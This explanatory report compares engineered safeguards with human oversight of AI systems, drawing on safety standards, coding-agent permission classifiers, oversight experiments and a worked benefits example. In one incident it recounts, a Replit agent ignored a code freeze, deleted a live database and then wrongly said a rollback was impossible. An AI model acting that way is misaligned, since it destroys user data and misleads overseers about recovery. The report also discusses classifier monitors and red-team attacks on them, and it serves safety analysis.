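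The conflict with the Act is smaller than it looks, because design includes more than training. For example, letting the loan system approve applications but never refuse them is a design decision, and the firm can enforce it with a few lines of ordinary code outside the model.

The order of the third and fourth steps is debatable. A person may know something that the model doesn't, and often fails for different reasons, which is valuable given the calculation above. A change inside the model applies to every decision and isn't subject to fatigue. Improving the model probably matters more if the system makes a hundred thousand decisions a day, since no staff could review them all, but a person could examine each decision if there were only ten a day.

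Which safeguards are available also depends on who is choosing them. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025), McDermid, Jia and Habli, three of the white paper's authors, distinguish "downstream" safety, which engineers assess for a particular use, from the "upstream" safety of a general model, such as whether it can evade human control. A company that sells a general model doesn't know which of its customers' databases are valuable, so it can't set their permission limits. It can train the model and offer tools for setting limits, but the customer has to set them, and the customer usually can't do much about the model. Machinery has the same division between the designer and the employer, and a ranking that ignores it will sometimes recommend a measure to someone who can't take it.

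### What functional-safety standards allow

An engineer who wants to put AI inside a trip or an interlock will find little support in existing standards. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. According to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, the mature standards in this field do not deal with AI, and some forbid it.

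The report follows the same three steps as the machinery standards, but covers AI only at the second step, guards and protective devices. This step includes conventional safeguards around equipment that AI controls.

It attributes the difficulty to testability. Engineers normally write a specification for a safety function, build it, and test it against the specification. A machine-learning system instead learns its behaviour from data, and may mishandle an important case that the data leave out. If it also keeps learning in service, its behaviour drifts from what the engineers tested.

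TR 5469 suggests sorting each use of AI by how close the AI is to the safety function and how far existing methods apply to the technology. Six usage levels describe closeness, from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions within the safety system, to D, where it is outside the safety function and cannot interfere with it. Existing methods apply fully to Class I technology and partly to Class II, but Class III needs new methods.

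*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) gives an example of level D, an AI system for refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. When a leak starts, the system estimates the leak rate, forecasts how the gas will spread, and shows operators how uncertain the forecast is. Operators can then act before the gas reaches a flammable concentration. If the gas does reach that concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves, whatever the AI has predicted.

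This arrangement keeps the strong safeguard simple and uses AI for something a simple device can't do. The forecast is also meant to help operators avoid costly emergency shutdowns. So far the researchers have tested the models on data from a laboratory channel, not a ship.

A wrong forecast cannot stop the shutdown from working, but in this design the AI and the shutdown read the same sensors. If the sensors fail to register the gas, the operators get no forecast and the valves stay open. An analyst could not count the early warning as a separate layer of protection against that fault, just as the alarm on the petrol tank's shared switch would not count as one.

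A guard model that can veto an agent's commands would be much nearer to A1 than to D, because the veto is itself the protection. That does not make the guard illegal or unwise. Functional-safety standards mainly cover injury and damage to property or the environment, so losing a database of orders is mostly outside their scope. But a firm that put such a guard in charge of a valve would have trouble showing that it met the standards.

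TS 22440, the technical specification succeeding TR 5469, should eventually turn that report's suggestions into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification is meant to address gaps in existing standards that make it hard for industries to adopt AI. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the scope of the first part includes both AI within a safety function and non-AI functions that protect people from an AI system. The specification was still a draft when Flehmig and colleagues wrote in October 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of its third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed in April.

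*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) is a message to a mailing list of safety engineers from the head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs. Kindermann thinks that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that an engineer may one day have to explain why they did not use AI that would have prevented an accident.

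### When users approve every prompt

Makers of coding agents have already had to choose between a human check and a guard model. Anthropic's Claude Code originally required the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue". Users could avoid this by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but then someone had to configure each new thing the agent needed to do. Users could also turn off the permission prompts.

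By 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks off, and almost half of active command-line users had created standing permissions, most of them broad enough to allow nearly anything. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval. They seem willing to review its work when the decision is worth their time, which is a reason to ask for approval less often and on larger decisions.

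Anthropic's main remedy is auto mode. In this mode a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode.

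To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring.

| | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |
| Either one | 943 of 1,053 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's statement that the testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed. Keeping the prompts as a second layer would therefore have added almost no protection. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier also stopped but only 5% of the ones it missed, which suggests that some commands looked harmless to both.

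The study is a fair test of clicking through prompts but not of careful review. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing at stake. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it reports that users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Still, a gap of this size would probably remain in a more realistic experiment.

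The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands, a modest result by industrial standards. That failure rate is just outside the range for the lowest safety integrity level and about what the fuel industry assumes for an operator responding to an alarm. The classifier beat the prompts because they had become such a poor safeguard, and it is still much less reliable than a good automatic trip.

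The classifier's failure rate is also not stable, as a level switch's is. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and recommended improvements, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A change that fixes one weakness can create another, so a firm has to repeat the whole test after every update.

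None of these tests directly measures the figure that mattered in the earlier calculation, because the testers' dangerous command and Apollo's attacks were planted, not mistakes the agent made itself. Anthropic's data on real use come closer. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. That favours the classifier, although an AI model graded the sessions, and people who keep manual approval may be doing different work from those who use auto mode.

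Anthropic has also added "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. The rule is fixed, but a model still decides whether an action falls under it, so hard denies are less dependable than a permission limit that blocks the outside address altogether. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended running the feature in an isolated environment, which would add a simple limit on the harm done if the more complicated classifier approved a dangerous action.

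### Two remedies after agents caused trouble

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose software builds apps from plain instructions, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. This was an administrative control, and it failed with the agent as such controls sometimes fail with people. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then wrongly said a rollback was impossible, but that Lemkin recovered the data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration, and Replit was using one database for previews, testing and live operation.

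Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of the development database from the live one. He said the separation was meant to prevent such deletions "categorically", according to The Stack. Replit also improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation appears to have lasted. Replit's current documentation shows the live database opening as read-only in its database tool, and the company now runs the two kinds of database on different infrastructure.

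This is close to what Wayne recommends, and it doesn't require the agent to understand or obey anything. But Replit still warns that developers can lose data by publishing a badly planned update that alters the live database.

Amazon's case began with an engineered control that had been set wrongly. In December 2025 a spending tracker for customers of AWS, its cloud business, went down in one region. The Financial Times attributed this to an AI agent. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, and The Stack reports that an engineer's role carried broader permissions than expected. The two explanations are compatible, because an overly broad permission does more damage when an agent is using it, though Amazon says any tool or manual action could have caused the same fault. Amazon later added several safeguards, and the one it names is "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access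 to the live system.

On the ordinary ranking, Replit chose the better remedy. But Replit's agent didn't need the live database during development, so Replit could remove its access. Amazon couldn't simply do the same, because AWS engineers have to work on live systems. A second engineer might also notice a role that is too broad, a mistake that permission limits are prone to. However, reviewers may approve requests as readily as Claude Code's users did, and a busy team may produce a lot of them. Neither company has published figures on how well its remedy has worked, and Amazon's unnamed safeguards may include engineered ones.

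A second Amazon case is often cited as an example of human sign-off, though the evidence is disputed. After several failures of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the press reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports both this claim and the company's denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, made in internal documents obtained by CNBC. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the temporary measures covered about 335 systems.

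According to Amazon, only one of the failures involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says its systems let the mistake affect more than it should have. Peer review might have caught the bad advice, but fixing the systems would require a limit on how much of the site one team's change can affect. Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but does not say whether it added such a limit.

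## Whether a person overseeing AI is only a weak safeguard

By the hierarchy's reasoning, a firm should not rely heavily on the engineer who reviews a colleague's access to Amazon's live systems or the officer who checks a bank's automated refusals, because both are administrative controls. Yet the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, and the York researchers rank human control above changes to the model itself. Critics say reviewers have too little time for each case, defer to the machine, and take the blame for results they could not change. Defenders reply that catching errors is only part of an overseer's job.

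### Why a reviewer may fail

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions use personal data, lists a dozen assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. Some concern the system, such as the assumption that it will hand unusual cases to a person. The system may not detect that a case is unusual, and even if it does, it needs an explicit mechanism for handing the case over. Other assumptions are that overseers know when to intervene, have the authority to do so, and want to protect the people affected.

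Two of the EDPS's cases come from welfare offices. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia, the Robodebt system compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but managers set volume targets, and many staff processed the notices without proper review. According to the EDPS, these employees understood the system well enough to override it. Better training would therefore have done little, because the targets discouraged overrides.

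The EDPS picked these cases to illustrate failure, so they don't show how often oversight fails. It is also hard to tell from agreement alone whether people are deferring to a system. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have been accepting them without checking, or the system may usually have been right. To tell the difference, an auditor needs to know how often officers agreed with the system when it was wrong.

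The complaint about blame is older than AI. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a collision of the US destroyer John S. McCain that killed ten sailors. The type on the ship's new touchscreens was so small that neither helmsman realised which station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers. It later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with physical ones, which it would have done at the start had it followed the hierarchy of controls.

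### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 multiple-choice questions each on the rules for food stamps. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a suggestion with each question, as if from a chatbot. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance, so they could set the accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

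| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Good advice helped a lot, but caseworkers with the best chatbots were still about 20 points less accurate than the chatbots alone.

An overseer matters most when the machine is wrong. Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot got 18.5% of those questions right, compared with 38% for the control group on the same questions. On the easy questions, of which there were only four, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%. As a check on the chatbot, these caseworkers missed more than four errors in five, whereas the fuel industry assumes that an operator misses one alarm in ten.

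Much of that failure was due to the difficulty of the questions, since people working alone also got most of them wrong. The rest was due to seeing the wrong answer first. Reviewers could therefore record their own answer before they see the machine's, as the EDPS also recommends for work that isn't urgent. On these figures, that could at best double the share of errors they catch. It might not take much longer, because caseworkers spent about as long on a question with the chatbot (37 seconds) as without it (38).

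The experiment probably understates what a specialist could do. These caseworkers advise claimants and do not decide who is eligible, only 4% were very familiar with the material, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. More worryingly, they could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not vary significantly with its quality.

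Overseers did no better at catching discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Germany and Italy. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

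Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, but neither very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still affected their choices. Professionals without AI advice somewhat favoured women, those with the generic AI favoured men, and those with the fair AI showed no gender bias. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. In follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

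This was a game with small payments, and the "applicants" had been recruited to do sums and take part in a lending exercise. Real staff might take more care. But few employers tell their staff that the system they use discriminates, so real overseers may have less warning than the ones in the game did.

Both experiments suggest that deference is only part of the problem. Gaudeul and colleagues call what they observed algorithm aversion, and the caseworkers rejected good suggestions as well as accepting bad ones. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. Reviewers need some way to tell which outputs are wrong. Explanations from the system may help, but the evidence is mixed. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong advice with a simple explanation made their choice of antidepressants less accurate. *Fairness Explanations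 Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, reports the improvement stated in its title.

Across many kinds of task, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which updates a 2024 meta-analysis, reports a gain of 0.53 standard deviations over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. The 2024 figures were 0.64 and 0.23. The earlier analysis found no overall shortfall in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, but the update gives no sign that the shortfall is disappearing.

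The 2024 analysis also found that the result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that analysis, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. If that still holds, a reviewer's value as an error detector will shrink as AI improves, and on some tasks the reviewer will add more errors than they remove. But results differ so much between studies that the average is a poor predictor of how any one arrangement will perform. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on oversight consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, so it may be weak evidence of how overseers work in practice.

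Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MIDAS to identify fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of its findings were wrong when no person was involved, and 44% when somebody reviewed them. If reviewers started with the same mix, 93 false accusations and 7 true ones in every 100, and kept all the true ones, they must have thrown out about 87 of the false ones, or 94%, to bring the false share down to 44%. That 94% is only an illustration, because the reviewed cases may have been different from the start. Still, the case shows that reviewers can be very useful when a system makes gross errors that are visible in the file.

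A reviewer who catches 94% of errors is a much stronger safeguard than one who catches fewer than 20%. A firm that wants to claim a failure probability for its overseers therefore has to measure how often they miss its own system's mistakes, as it would for a guard model.

### Authority, reasons and somebody to answer

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a regulator might want a person involved in automated decisions. The person may be there to correct errors or take over when the system breaks down, but also to give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, be accountable, or slow things down. A regulator could reasonably want some of these even if they made decisions less accurate.

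The best reply to the hierarchy's low ranking of people is that human oversight has value that a failure probability doesn't measure. Someone who loses a benefit is owed more than a high probability that the decision was correct. The decision should come from a body with legal authority, and somebody should be able to explain it, listen to the person's response and take responsibility for any mistake. An overseer can also question the goal. If an agency aims to recover as much money as possible, a more accurate system may only help it do so more efficiently.

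It is less clear that the argument requires a reviewer on every decision. Where the rules leave no discretion, such as whether income is below a fixed limit, a clerk who approves each result adds little authority to it. The people who set the limit and decided what the system may do are exercising the authority. Where the law leaves room for judgement, as with parole or waiving a debt because of hardship, whoever makes the individual decision exercises authority, so that should be a person with time to think about it.

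Accountability is an even stronger reason to look beyond the reviewer. It is fair to hold people accountable for a decision only if they could have made it differently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight arrangements often fail for reasons outside the overseer's control, and warns that the law should not make that person a scapegoat. The Robodebt staff who processed notices to meet a target were much less responsible for the result than the managers who set the target. It is better to hold to account a named senior official who chose the system, decided the caseload and can withdraw the system.

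A reviewer who only reads files also doesn't hear the person affected, which requires contact such as an interview or an appeal. Human officials do not always handle this contact well. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), benefits applicants complained that they got no clear reasons for decisions and that caseworkers interpreted the same rules differently. They hoped AI would make interpretation more consistent.

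An individual reviewer can rarely change the goal. The professionals in the Commission's experiment showed no wish to challenge their employers' guidelines. Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time, because each refusal may look reasonable even when the pattern does not. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's EU Policy Lab concludes that organisations should move from individual oversight to an integrated system that also monitors outcomes. Monitoring outcomes is a job for someone "over the loop", which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines as a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

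The argument from authority therefore mostly supports giving people the power to set limits, hear appeals and stop the system. It also supports having a person review each decision where the law calls for judgement, and there is a good case for doing the same where an appeal would come too late to undo the harm. Even then, the reviewer's approval is meaningless unless the organisation gives them enough time.

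These powers also have weaknesses. Appeals help only the people who file them. An official who can stop the system must first learn that something is wrong. Officials usually check a sample of decisions, which finds errors after they have taken effect and may miss those that affect only a small group. An agency can measure some of this by recording how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they win. It can also rehearse a shutdown. At Buncefield, a rehearsal would have revealed that the stop button did not work.

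### Control before the harm, oversight after it

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which laws tend to conflate. Control consists of operational measures, taken before or while a system acts, that prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and detects failures, corrects them or gives people reasons to avoid them. A permission limit is control, and so is requiring an officer to approve a decision before it takes effect. They call an appeal to a human reviewer remedial oversight. The AI Act uses "human oversight" for much of what they would call control.

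Oversight without any means of control is limited to repair and deterrence. An appeal cannot prevent a wrongful decision, however good the person who hears it, and someone who notices a pattern of errors can prevent the next one only by using a control. Human control fails when the system acts too fast or the person does not understand its output. Manheim and Homewood therefore want firms to state, for each risk, which method they use, what it depends on and how it could fail. They treat accountability as a further requirement that oversight can support but not guarantee.

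In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They set out three conditions for an overseer to notice a problem and two for acting on it. The examples of failure below come from the cases above or are plausible hypotheticals set in a benefits office.

| Condition | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Does the overseer have the facts that would reveal a problem? | The claimant's explanation is not in the file |
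| The overseer can detect it | Do the relevant signs stand out? | A warning sits among hundreds of routine entries |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | Do they draw the right conclusion? | Caseworkers take a wrong suggestion for a right one |
| The overseer is able to act | Do they have the authority, skill and willingness? | Managers forbid staff to override the algorithm |
| An intervention is feasible | Would anything they can do work in time? | The rent is already overdue |

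Except for willingness, these conditions are close to what Leveson asks for in a control room. They are demanding because oversight fails if any one of them fails. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

Gaube and colleagues divide overseers into layers. Some watch individual outputs as they appear, some look for problems across many decisions and can have the system retrained, and some enforce legal and contractual duties. The researchers tried their framework on four uses of AI, including hiring, where they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. These trials tested whether people could use the framework to find gaps, not whether filling the gaps reduced harm. They also raise a problem that no wording will solve: people who rely on AI get less practice, and may lose the expertise they need to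 oversee it.

### A decision to stop a benefit

Suppose an AI system checks whether people on housing benefit are still entitled to it. It decides to stop one woman's payments because it counts three bank deposits as income, which puts her above the limit. The deposits were loan repayments from her sister, which the rules don't count as income. If the payments stop, she will miss her rent.

A safety engineer would start by limiting what the system can do. The agency could program its payment software to block any stoppage until the claimant has received the reason and has either replied or had 30 days to do so. This interlock works even if the AI is badly wrong and every officer is busy. Somebody still has to read the replies, so it is partly a human safeguard. But the engineer would see little point in having an officer check the file first, because an officer who reads the same bank records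 will probably reach the same conclusion as the AI, which is a common-cause failure.

This design removes discretion and leaves no person to answer for the result. If the deposits really had been income, but the woman had spent the money on a funeral, the interlock would delay the stoppage and then allow it. Nobody in the design has the authority to make an exception or to ask whether the income limit is sensible. Delay also costs money. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a year to stop payments, 9,000 of them correct, and the benefit averages $500 a month, an extra month of payments to people who are no longer entitled costs up to $4.5 million a year.

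Someone who values authority and accountability would choose a named official who answers for the system, can switch it off and sets a limit on wrongful stoppages. The woman could appeal to an officer, explain the deposits and ask for the decision to be reversed. The officer would have the power to do so and could also consider hardship. However, she may be in arrears before anyone hears her appeal, and this design doesn't help people who never appeal.

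An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much these losses matter. In this example, 1,000 of the 10,000 stoppages are wrong, 30% of the people wrongly cut off appeal, 60% reply if the agency asks them first, and officers correct 90% of the mistakes they hear about. People who ignored the agency's letter or failed to convince the officer are less likely to appeal later, so the appeal rate for them is set at only 10%.

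| Safeguard | Wrongful stoppages that take effect | Never put right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Officer checks every file and catches one error in five | 800 | 800 |
| Officer checks every file and catches nine in ten | 100 | 100 |
| Appeal only | 1,000 | 730 |
| Chance to reply before payments stop | 460 | 460 |
| Chance to reply, then appeal | 460 | about 420 |
| Chance to reply, and an officer who reaches half of those who don't | 280 | 280 |

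Having a reviewer on every file is the best safeguard in the table if the system's mistakes are visible in the records, such as a payment entered twice, but it is nearly the worst, and close to useless, if they are hidden like the mistake in the woman's case. The agency can find out which kind it is dealing with by interviewing a random sample of the people it is about to cut off. Until it does, it has no basis for claiming that the reviewer protects anyone.

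The two views come closest on hearing from the claimant. Defenders of human authority consider it a matter of respect, while engineers value it because it brings in information that neither the AI nor the file contains. This makes it a more independent safeguard than another review of the same records. Adding an appeal prevents fewer lasting errors than its success rate suggests, because the people who don't reply to a letter are largely the same people who don't appeal.

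Claimants who don't reply are the hardest to protect under either design. MIDAS sent its questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, and treated a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. If 40% of claimants fail to reply, an officer would have to try to telephone about 4,000 people, compared with checking 10,000 files. The officer will sometimes forget to call, but the payment software could at least keep paying each claimant until the officer has recorded an attempt.
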